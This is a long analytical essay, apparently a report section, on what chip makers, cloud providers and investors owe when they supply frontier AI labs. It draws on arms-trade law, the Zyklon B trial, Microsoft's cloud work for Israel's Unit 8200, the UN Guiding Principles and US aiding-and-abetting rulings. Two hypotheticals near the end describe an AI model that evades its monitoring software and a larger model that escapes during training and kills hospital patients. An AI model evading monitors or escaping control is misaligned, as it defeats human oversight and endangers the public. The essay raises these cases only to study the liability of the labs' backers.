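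The most obvious difference is that AI chips do a great deal of good. People use Claude to write software, and the same processors could help to find new drugs. That defence is weaker for sales to a frontier lab than for sales to a hospital. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 at least 66% of Anthropic's computing went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and at most 27% on serving customers. Most of the computing therefore went towards building the next models, which is where Amodei sees the danger. But customers can't benefit from a model until it has been trained, so some of that computing should count towards the benefits too.

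A lab also has no intended victim and succeeds only if nothing terrible happens, whereas a government that buys bombs usually plans to use them on somebody, or at least to threaten somebody. The chip maker's conduct is therefore much less bad than that of a dealer who arms a massacre, but the lack of an intended victim doesn't make it innocent, as Anna's loan to Ben showed. A better comparison may be a company that sells explosives to a careless quarry beside a town.

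A cloud company has less excuse than an arms dealer in one respect. It keeps the machines its customers use and can go on asking what they are being used for, whereas a dealer can do little about how a buyer uses a rifle after delivering it.

### Knowledge and the Zyklon B trial

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) has separate rules for sellers who know of a wrong and sellers who only fear one. Under Article 6, a government may not authorise a transfer of arms if it knows at the time that they would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes such as attacks on civilians. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, explains in its guidance that the government must then refuse. It must do so even if the buyer promises good behaviour.

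A British military court in Hamburg tried the extreme case of such knowledge in March 1946. The defendants were from Tesch & Stabenow, which supplied Zyklon B, the cyanide gas the SS used to murder around a million people, most of them Jews. The product was legal, and pest controllers had used hydrogen cyanide for many years before the war (Executed Today, 2017). *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report, classifies the trial as one about the complicity of industrialists in murder.

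The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the company had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose. They did not have to find that the accused wanted anyone dead. The owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, denied knowing, but the court convicted both and sentenced them to death. It acquitted the company's technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that even if Drosihn knew about the killings, he could not be guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the deliveries.

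Tesch would have struggled to claim that he was replaceable. In a sworn statement held by The National Archives, he said his company had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe, an area that included Auschwitz.

No chip maker is in Tesch's position, because he supplied a killing that was already under way, while Nvidia supplies companies that hope nobody will die. But two parts of the court's reasoning still apply. A product's ordinary uses don't protect a seller who knows of a particular terrible use, and blame falls on the people who can stop the deliveries. A chip maker would move closer to Tesch if, for example, an outside evaluator told it that a lab had lost control of a model and meant to go on training it. Its executives would then know about a specific danger and could stop supplying the lab.

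### Risk and the word "overriding"

Article 7 applies when a government doesn't know that a wrong will happen. The government must assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war, among other harms. SIPRI (2021), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, explains that the government must then consider whether any measures could reduce the risk. It must refuse the export if the remaining risk is "overriding".

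That word is contentious, according to *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, a legal commentary. When Switzerland joined, it declared that it would refuse an export if the harm was still more likely than not after measures to reduce it. New Zealand declared that a "substantial" risk was enough to refuse one.

If a large order from a frontier lab raised the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the Swiss reading would still let Nvidia fill it, because the harm would be far less likely than not. New Zealand's reading would probably allow the sale too, since few people would call 0.1% substantial. Yet such an increase would mean 8 million expected deaths, far more than most arms shipments could cause. The drafters had ordinary weapons in mind, whose harms are more likely and much smaller. A test for chip sales would have to count the size of the harm as well as its probability.

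A chip maker applying Article 7 would also have to count the benefits, because the article has governments consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security as well as whether they would undermine them. Someone who thinks that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer could argue that selling it chips easily passes this test. The more useful part of Article 7 for the company is the middle step, which requires the seller to consider what would make the sale safer before deciding whether to sell.

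The Arms Trade Treaty does not bind Nvidia, because it places duties on states, not companies, and covers only weapons, ammunition and their parts. It came into force in 2014 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* status page. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The treaty is useful here as evidence of what many governments have thought reasonable to ask before a dangerous sale.

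### Chips in Russian missiles

Some chip makers have already been sued over weapons, though not over AI. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas over Russian missile and drone attacks that had killed or injured people. They alleged that government agencies, journalists and investigators had warned the companies that their chips were reaching Russian and Iranian weapons makers, and that the companies had failed to screen their distributors properly (complaint quoted in The Texas Lawbook). One of the defendants, AMD, also supplies Anthropic.

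The companies' lawyers asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the claims at a hearing in May 2026 (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). Texas Instruments' lawyer said that his clients sold lawful products, that nobody knew how the chips had got into the weapons, and that the missiles contained chips from many manufacturers. The Ukrainians' lawyer replied that export law requires companies to know their customers and look for red flags. When the judge asked how anyone could tell what ordinary care was, the lawyer cited "expert testimony and common sense."

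On 1 July Fitzwater dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the companies caused their injuries. Under the test he applied, a company's conduct must be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm must not have happened without it (Curriden, *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation*, 2026). He let the plaintiffs file a new version of their complaint (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026), and in August the companies asked him to dismiss that too. At a hearing on 6 November he seemed to doubt that the companies had any duty under Texas law to keep their parts out of Russian missiles (Brewer, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*).

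The plaintiffs have to trace ordinary components through unknown middlemen into a particular missile, which is difficult. Someone harmed by a frontier model could identify the supplier much more easily, because the lab's contracts show who supplied its computing. The supplier would have trouble claiming that it didn't know where its chips had gone, but it could still argue that the lab would have rented chips elsewhere. US Supreme Court rulings also make claims against suppliers who aid a wrong harder to win for other reasons.

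### What a careful supplier could do

A supplier can start by checking its customers, as banks do. It would confirm the buyer's identity and owners, ask what the chips are for, and look into anything odd, such as a new company with no staff that orders thousands of processors. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Such checks help catch smugglers and anonymous users, but they do little to reduce the risks from companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose identities and plans are already well known.

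When a supplier already knows the lab, it needs information about the training run. A cloud company can estimate the run's size without reading any of the lab's data. If a lab runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total is 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds, or about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 80 times the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The supplier could ask for notice of any run above an agreed size, and for tests of the model's dangerous abilities before, during and after the run.

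One objection is that many suppliers are the labs' rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI, and Anthropic warned investors that they might use what they learn about its computing needs to compete with it. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to show them its training plans. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would solve most of this problem, because the supplier would need only their verdict. A supplier could write the promise to admit evaluators into its contract, so that a lab that broke it would lose computing capacity as well as goodwill.

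Conditions like these work best when they are set before the contract is signed. Anthropic can't easily leave its long contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and those companies presumably can't add new demands halfway through. SpaceXAI has more freedom because either side can cancel its contract on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January and March 2027. But SpaceXAI also runs a rival lab, so people would suspect its motives if it cancelled for safety reasons.

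A lab that rents from six companies can keep each from seeing the whole of its training, which can defeat any single supplier's checks. Anthropic is also moving some of its computing into data centres that it will lease and run with partners, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, and has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Nvidia sees even less than the cloud companies once it has sold a chip. Suppliers could give their figures to a public authority that adds them up, but an authority with the power and staff to do this would first have to be set up.

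Refusing to sell is the last resort, and when one supplier refuses alone, its chips mostly go to another buyer. Refusal accomplishes more if the supplier tells the public why, since regulators and other suppliers can then act on the warning. If several suppliers agreed to refuse, they could stop a lab, but competition authorities might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

### Leaving it to governments

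Suppliers can reply that governments should decide who gets dangerous technology. Intel's lawyer argued a version of this in Texas, saying that export controls belong to the federal government and that the state claims conflict with them. There is a good case for leaving the decision to governments. Nobody elected Nvidia, and a chip maker that chose which labs could train large models would have alarming power over an industry in which it owns shares. A law would bind every supplier, so no company could excuse a sale by saying that a competitor would have made it instead. Governments can also see intelligence reports that a vendor can't.

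The argument is strongest where a government has made a decision. Nvidia has a fair defence if it sells to a buyer whom officials have examined and approved. But no US law sets a level of catastrophic risk above which a lab may not buy chips, and the president has dismissed the warnings as a hoax. Since no official is making that decision, a seller who waits for one while continuing to sell is making the choice itself. Fitzwater also gave the argument limited support. He held that federal law did not block the Ukrainians' claims, so a company may sometimes owe more than compliance with export rules, although he later questioned whether Texas law imposed any duty at all.

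Companies also help shape the rules they say they will follow. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly called US limits on selling AI chips to China a failure. He may be right about those limits, which concern national security more than the risk of losing control of AI. Still, a supplier can't fairly leave safety to governments and then fight every restriction that would reduce its sales. If Nvidia thinks officials should decide, it could tell them who is buying its chips in large numbers and support a law requiring outside tests before the largest training runs. It could do both without judging any lab itself.

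## Microsoft's cloud and the Israeli military

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after reporters revealed that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The case is a rare public example of a cloud company finding out what a customer was doing and acting on it, although nobody involved was building a frontier model and the alleged harms were surveillance and air strikes. Microsoft says its human rights work is aligned with the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a standard written for such situations. The principles also offer a way to work out what a lab's backers owe to the people its work could harm.

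### What Microsoft found

The *Guardian* published the investigation on 6 August 2025. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, met Satya Nadella in late 2021 and won his support for a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then built a system that stored recordings of millions of mobile calls made by Palestinians each day. Three sources from the unit told the reporters that the military had used the recordings to plan air strikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules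 for conflict zones*, 2026).

Microsoft had already announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. IHRB's explanation for what they missed is that staff in Israel, some of them former members of Unit 8200, may have concealed what they knew.

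Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, but nobody opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported "elements" of the *Guardian*'s reporting and that Microsoft had disabled the services concerned. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself.

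Microsoft conceded that the ministry had used the storage and the AI, but it has not confirmed what the files contained or how the military used them. Its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft still sells other services to the ministry.

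The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*). Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the reporters. The ministry has since moved some of its other cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to an Israeli newspaper report summarised in JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*.

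A shareholder proposal from IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, notes that reporters discovered the misuse, although Microsoft had a human rights programme and had just finished a review. But the second review found its evidence in records Microsoft already had. A cloud company can learn a good deal about a customer from its own invoices and emails if it asks the right questions.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

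The Guiding Principles cover every business, whatever its size or ownership. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, but they create no new obligations in international law. They don't cover private individuals, so they don't apply to Elena, who owns 12 Anthropic shares.

Principle 13 distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in harm. The table combines these with what Principles 19 and 22 say the company should do in response, and with examples adapted from later advice by the UN human rights office.

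| The company's part | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm, because its own conduct is enough to produce it | A bank refuses to hire women | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes, by helping or encouraging somebody else to cause the harm | A bank finances a road that it knows could force villagers from their homes, and asks for no safeguards | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to provide a remedy |
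| Its product or service is directly linked to the harm, though it did not contribute | A bank finances a factory whose owner breaks the agreed safety rules | Use its leverage, and consider leaving if that fails; it need not provide a remedy itself |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm. A company without enough of it should try to get more, for example by offering that party incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people.

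This sequence leaves little room for the excuse that another company would supply the customer. Microsoft presumably knew that Unit 8200 could go elsewhere, but the Principles still required it to consider leaving, because a company that can't change a customer's conduct shouldn't simply carry on. A replaceable supplier may therefore have to drop a customer even if doing so saves nobody. Kutz could accept this more easily than Gardner, who holds that complicity requires a causal contribution.

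Under Principle 17, companies should look for actual and potential harm to people before anyone complains, act on what they find, check whether the action worked and report on it. This process, called human rights due diligence, should start as early as possible in a new business relationship, since the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. It doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid legal liability.

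### How a financier becomes a contributor

In January 2017 a group of large banks known as the Thun Group published a paper on how these rules applied to them. BankTrack (2017), a campaign group that monitors banks, objected that the paper unilaterally declared that banks would not generally cause or contribute to harm arising from their clients' operations. In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017), the Principles' main author, accepted that investment banks may have a harder task than a mining company because their business relationships are so varied, but pointed out that other businesses faced the same difficulty.

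BankTrack asked the UN human rights office, OHCHR, to settle the matter. The office replied that many harms connected with a bank's lending will fall into the "directly linked" category, but described two ways a bank can move along a continuum towards contributing to the harm.

A bank can incentivise harm through a specific decision that makes it more likely. For example, it might advise a client to cut costs on a construction project when the cuts are likely to destroy the livelihoods of people nearby. A bank can also facilitate harm if it knew or should have known of the danger and did nothing to make the client reduce it. Lending money alone is not enough. But a bank that was at first only linked to an abuse can eventually become a contributor if it learns that the abuse is continuing and takes no reasonable steps. Reasonable steps include raising the problem with the client's board, persuading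 other lenders to do the same, and making further finance depend on a solution.

OHCHR judges the bank by what it did or failed to do, whether or not harm follows, so a careful bank doesn't become a contributor because its client deceived it, and a careless bank isn't excused if no harm results. Most of us would judge Anna the same way on the night Ben gets home safely.

The banks did not concede. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy*, an article on the dispute, criticizes the banks' paper for returning the debate to whether finance can contribute to abuse at all, when the more useful question was how banks should help the victims.

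Microsoft's position on the continuum is also uncertain. In its final account, Microsoft uses all three terms to describe its human rights programme but does not say which one applies to Unit 8200. IHRB repeats the *Guardian*'s allegation that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war. It adds that some engineers apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. If so, Microsoft did much more than rent out storage, and its engineers' knowledge should count as part of the company's. However, its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, and headquarters acted within seven weeks of the article.

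Whether Microsoft contributed to the harm matters to the people whose calls the unit recorded, because the company owes them a remedy only if it did. None of the five follow-up measures in Microsoft's final account offers them anything. According to OHCHR, a company that denies contributing need not provide a remedy until a court or another binding process requires it to, but it should cooperate in good faith with any legitimate attempt to decide whether it contributed.

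### Four backers of the same lab

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a lab's newest model can evade its monitoring software. The lab's managers decide to train a larger model anyway, and the evaluator's report becomes public. A venture fund, a cloud provider, an insurance company and an index fund all back the lab. OHCHR was advising corporate and investment banks, so applying its reasoning to these four backers involves some extrapolation.

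The venture fund invested early, and its partner Ines sits on the lab's board. If she has made the fund's next $200 million depend on a launch by June, the fund is incentivising the risk, much like the bank that urged its client to cut costs. If she reads the report and stays silent, the fund is facilitating the risk. If she votes against the training run, asks the other investors to hold back their money and loses, the fund is probably only linked to whatever follows. Its early money may have done more to build the lab than anyone else's, but how it handled the dangers it knew about matters most on this test.

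The cloud provider supplies the chips, along with engineers who design the system around the lab's needs. This resembles the customised area of Azure and is hard to describe as ordinary commerce. If the provider does nothing once the report is public, it becomes a contributor. It has a good deal of leverage, because a lab can't move training that uses 100,000 chips as easily as Unit 8200 could move stored files. But Microsoft could disable the unit's services because its terms prohibited what the unit was allegedly doing, and a provider whose contract has no rule about unsafe training may have to break the contract to do the same.

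The insurance company owns 0.5% of the lab's shares, all bought from other holders, so it has given the lab no money. The OECD's 2017 guidance for institutional investors, on which the UN human rights office advised, treats even a small shareholding as a business relationship that can link an investor to harm. Small shareholders would rarely count as contributing to that harm, though. The insurer should write to the board, join other shareholders and vote for a proposal to fix the monitoring, as some Microsoft shareholders did over the company's human rights checks in December 2025. If nothing changes, it should consider selling.

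The insurer probably wouldn't become a contributor by staying silent for years, as a bank might. Contribution requires more than a trivial effect on the client, and a holder of 0.5% can't do much by itself. A shareholder with 15% would find it harder to claim that it had so little influence.

The index fund is linked in the same way, but its manager may run dozens of funds and cast 8% of the votes. The manager has more leverage than the insurer but is less free to sell, because it has promised its customers to hold whatever the index contains.

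### Can a shareholding be "crucial"?

According to the commentary on Principle 19, a company may find it hard to leave a harmful relationship that is "crucial". A relationship may be crucial if it provides a product or service that is essential to the company's business and that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. For example, a car maker might depend on a single factory for its brakes.

An index manager can argue that large companies are crucial to it in this sense, because its business is tracking the market and no other share can replace Anthropic's. If Anthropic made up 3% of the index and its shares doubled while all the others stayed flat, the index would rise 3% and a fund without Anthropic would earn nothing. A saver with $100,000 in that fund would miss out on about $3,000. Norway had a similar worry about large technology companies when it suspended its oil fund's ethical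 exclusions.

The argument reads the clause very broadly. A share provides a financial return, as thousands of other shares do, and a fund that misses 3% in one year can still operate. The manager also chose the index, or offered it to customers who could have chosen another. Companies also take up more of an index as they grow, so on this reading investors would have the best excuse for keeping the companies that can do the most damage.

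A pension fund that hires the manager and chooses the index can't blame the manager for following its instructions. It could ask for an index that leaves out certain companies, or tell the manager how to vote.

The dispute matters less than it seems to, because the clause gives a company more time but doesn't excuse it from acting. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company must see change before deciding whether to leave. While it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and be ready to accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position. An index manager that holds a lab's shares and always votes with the lab's management fails this test, even if the holding is crucial.

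A cloud provider would find the clause harder to use, because the commentary's example concerns something that a company needs to obtain, and a lab that pays the provider billions is a customer. Microsoft could say that it needs OpenAI's models for its own products, but other labs sell models too.

### A risk to everyone

Under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its irremediable character (whether anyone can put it right). Unit 8200's alleged surveillance affected a very large number of people. The recordings could be deleted, but any deaths from air strikes that relied on them would be irreversible. Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three criteria.

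The Principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones, so they can apply to a danger like this. OHCHR treats severity as the most important factor in deciding how thorough due diligence should be. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irreversible. A backer that accepts the labs' warnings should therefore examine the labs more closely than almost any other investment in its portfolio.

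However, none of the three criteria measures probability. They rate a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction as no more severe than a 1 in a billion chance, though only the first would justify refusing to finance a lab. The Arms Trade Treaty's test has the opposite weakness, since it can allow a sale when the harm is enormous but unlikely. A backer has to weigh both severity and probability, and the Guiding Principles don't explain how.

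Judging by severity alone could also make companies neglect people who are suffering now. If Microsoft had put the risk of extinction first in 2025 and dealt with Unit 8200 only when it had time, it would have followed Principle 24 literally but treated Palestinians very badly. The sensible reading is that a company with Microsoft's resources should deal with both.

Another difficulty is that due diligence is meant to identify "specific impacts on specific people", whom the company should then consult, and no company can consult 8 billion people. The Principles let a company turn to independent experts and civil society groups when it can't reach those affected. Outside evaluators inside the labs could fill part of that role, although they are better at reporting how dangerous a model is than whether the public accepts the danger.

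Remedy fits worst of all, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so a contributor's extra duty to help with a remedy would mean nothing. For the worst outcomes, only the duty to prevent them remains, and it falls on both contributors and linked companies. An investor would gain little by arguing that it is only linked to a lab, because it would still have to use its leverage.

The Principles also give labs some support. A backer who considers leaving must ask whether its departure would make things worse for people, which might be true if a careful lab lost ground to a reckless one. Amodei defends Anthropic with this argument. But the hope that AI will cure diseases is no defence, because under Principle 11 a company can't offset a failure to respect human rights by doing good elsewhere.

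In February 2026 the OECD published more specific guidance for AI, its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes it as a tool to help companies follow the OECD's rules for multinational companies and its principles on AI. All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the European Union back it, according to the OECD's *Responsible AI guidance compass for businesses*. It is meant for companies throughout the AI value chain, so it is relevant to labs' suppliers. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that had lobbied over the text, welcomes the guidance's approach but regrets that it fails to identify many of the human and environmental risks of AI. Backers can use the guidance to organise their checks, but they still have to decide which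 risks to check for.

People who work on a system are often best placed to notice its dangers. Some of Microsoft's engineers apparently knew about the intelligence data, but headquarters learned of it from a newspaper. Microsoft now lets employees anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. A large investor or cloud provider could ask a lab for a similar channel that also sends reports to the backer, so that a researcher with Coxon's worries would not have to resign to be heard. If the backer is also a rival of the lab, an independent evaluator could receive the reports instead.

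## US court rulings on suppliers who aid a wrong

The Guiding Principles set standards for companies but give victims no right to sue, so people harmed by a frontier model would need another legal claim to seek compensation from its backers. In the United States the most obvious one is aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for knowingly helping another commit a wrong. Between 2023 and 2026 the Supreme Court decided four cases about companies accused of helping wrongdoers, and the companies won all four. The Court's reasons differed, and only some of them would protect a lab's suppliers.

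### The nightclub attack

On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people and injured 69 at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a 2016 law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gives the terrorists substantial assistance. They alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit and raise money, that recommendation algorithms had steered its videos towards likely sympathisers, and that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS.

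All nine justices rejected the claim in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, took the legal test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, an appeals court decision of 1983. Bernard Welch was a burglar who killed a man named Michael Halberstam during a break-in. Welch's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and apparently knew nothing about the killing. But she had lived with him for five years while he went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery. She kept the books, had the buyers make their cheques out to her, and falsified her tax returns. The court held her liable for Halberstam's death. Under its test, a helper is liable if:

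1. the person she helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury;
2. she was generally aware, when she helped, that she was playing a part in some illegal or wrongful activity; and
3. she knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

Courts judge whether help is substantial by the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Thomas warned against treating these factors as a checklist, because they all help show whether the helper took part in the wrong consciously and culpably. He also explained that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together. Victims need stronger evidence that the helper meant to further the wrong if her help was slight or remote, while a court can more easily infer that intent if her help was direct and extraordinary.

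Alassaf's relatives could show that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities, but not that the companies had knowingly given substantial assistance. Nobody alleged that the gunman had ever used the three platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. The companies had treated ISIS like their other billion or more users, and the algorithms matched any kind of content with whoever was likely to watch it. Thomas noted that Google might have shared only $50 of advertising money with ISIS, since the complaint gave no amount.

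A company that offers the same service to everyone usually does not meet the test, because offering that service is little evidence of its attitude to any one customer's crimes. Thomas compared the platforms to a mobile phone network that drug dealers use to arrange a sale. The relatives mainly complained that the companies had failed to stop ISIS, and US law seldom holds people liable for failing to act unless they already had a duty to act. Their theory would also have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

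Under the opinion, a supplier might still be liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way, or if its goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounts to aiding a foreseeable attack. Thomas cited a wartime case about a drug company that mailed morphine to a buyer in quantities far above normal. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the ruling was narrow and that its general principles would not necessarily apply in other areas of law.

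### Gun makers and Mexico

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor for negligence and related wrongs because traffickers were smuggling American guns to its drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits over criminals' misuse of guns, but makes an exception for a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico argued that the makers had done so by aiding dealers who sold guns illegally. Mexico accused them of supplying dealers they knew to be irresponsible, designing guns for criminal use and running advertisements that appealed to the cartels.

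The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) held, again unanimously, that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, so the Act barred the lawsuit. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers assisted. It accused them of helping unidentified rogue dealers, and an accusation that broad requires evidence of pervasive and culpable help. Mexico's complaint repeatedly described the makers as selling to everyone on equivalent terms. Kagan added, as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice of every independent shop just by failing to make it follow the law.

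Kagan's opinion does not settle whether the gun makers were careless. Under the 2005 Act, Mexico could not sue over ordinary carelessness in supplying the market, so it had to allege something worse. The Act protects only the gun industry. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that the industry can still lose a case with better evidence.

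### Music piracy

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of American homes. A monitoring firm hired by record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were copying music illegally. The record companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online to protect its subscription income while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills (Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026)). A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. Cox did prohibit piracy, issue warnings and suspend some accounts, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

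In March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Thomas wrote that a company contributes to copyright infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe. The copyright holder has to show that the company encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Showing that the company knew about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected that rule. She thought other kinds of liability for helping an infringer should remain available (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

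The Cox ruling interprets copyright law, so a state court deciding whether a supplier was negligent does not have to follow it. A lab's suppliers would like courts to apply the rule in other areas of law too. A cloud company would then nearly always be safe from liability, since it can tailor a data centre to training large models without tailoring it to reckless training.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

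Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government outlawed in 1999, sued Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment. They alleged that Cisco had designed and built a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, which officials used to find and torture them. According to the plaintiffs, the system analysed internet traffic for signs of Falun Gong activity, and Cisco's engineers in California kept upgrading it for years. They also said that Cisco had promised in its Chinese marketing material to support the government's "douzheng", or violent struggle, against the movement.

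The plaintiffs sued in 2011 and never got a trial. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly group that filed a brief supporting Cisco, says the sales were lawful and that Commerce Department regulations permitted them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) ended the case in June without deciding who was right. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that courts may not create new kinds of claim under that statute, because only Congress can do so and such cases interfere with foreign policy. The vote was six to three.

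One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law that allows claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that this law does not cover people who only help a torturer. Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber, for example, plainly subjects the prisoners to torture.

If the allegations are true, Cisco built a special system for one customer and knew what the customer wanted it for, whereas Twitter gave ISIS the same service as everyone else. Cisco would therefore have a hard time avoiding liability under the Taamneh test. The ruling means only that these two laws give the victims no claim against Cisco. It does not change what counts as negligence or aiding and abetting under state law.

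### The verdict against BNP Paribas

The French bank BNP Paribas lost a comparable case four months after the gun ruling. It had handled dollar payments for Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan while its forces and allied militias were killing civilians and driving them from their homes. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking sanctions, partly by hiding Sudanese customers' names from American banks. Three Sudanese refugees who had become US citizens then sued it for the abuse they had suffered. In October 2025 a federal jury in Manhattan awarded them more than $20 million in total.

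Judge Alvin Hellerstein had decided that Swiss law applied because much of the business went through the bank's Geneva office. As he read that law, an accomplice can be liable if it should have known it was contributing to a wrong, even if it did not know. This standard is close to Lepora and Goodin's moral threshold. The bank's lawyers told the jury that Sudan would have committed its crimes without BNP Paribas. This replaceability argument, which has troubled philosophers for 50 years, did not persuade the jurors.

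BNP Paribas said it would appeal, arguing that the verdict distorted Swiss law and that the judge had kept important evidence from the jury. An appeals court could overturn the award on either ground. Thousands of other Sudanese refugees have similar claims, so the bank has good reason to keep contesting the verdict. The Cisco ruling does not directly help the bank, because the refugees did not sue under the Alien Tort Statute.

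The refugees would have had a harder case under American rules. Thomas gave banks as an example of businesses that should not be liable for customers' crimes merely for carrying out routine transactions. The refugees could have answered that BNP Paribas provided an ordinary service in an unusual way by disguising payments. Nobody knows whether an American jury applying the Taamneh test would have accepted that.

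### Suing a lab's backers

The previous section described a lab that trains a larger model after an outside evaluator publicly reported that its current model can evade the monitoring software. Suppose the larger model escapes during training, spreads across the internet and disables the computers of several American hospital chains, and 3,000 patients die. Their families have losses of $30 billion, but the lab has only $8 billion, so the families sue the lab's cloud provider, the company that made its chips, and an insurance company that owns 0.5% of the lab's shares.

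None of the laws in the four cases gives the families a claim. The lab is not a terrorist organisation, and their complaint does not involve guns, music or torture. Even if some of the patients were foreign, the Cisco ruling would keep them from using the Alien Tort Statute. The families must rely on state law, and state judges may treat Taamneh as persuasive but do not have to follow it. Many states already use a similar test for aiding and abetting, including California, whose test governed Musk's claim against Microsoft.

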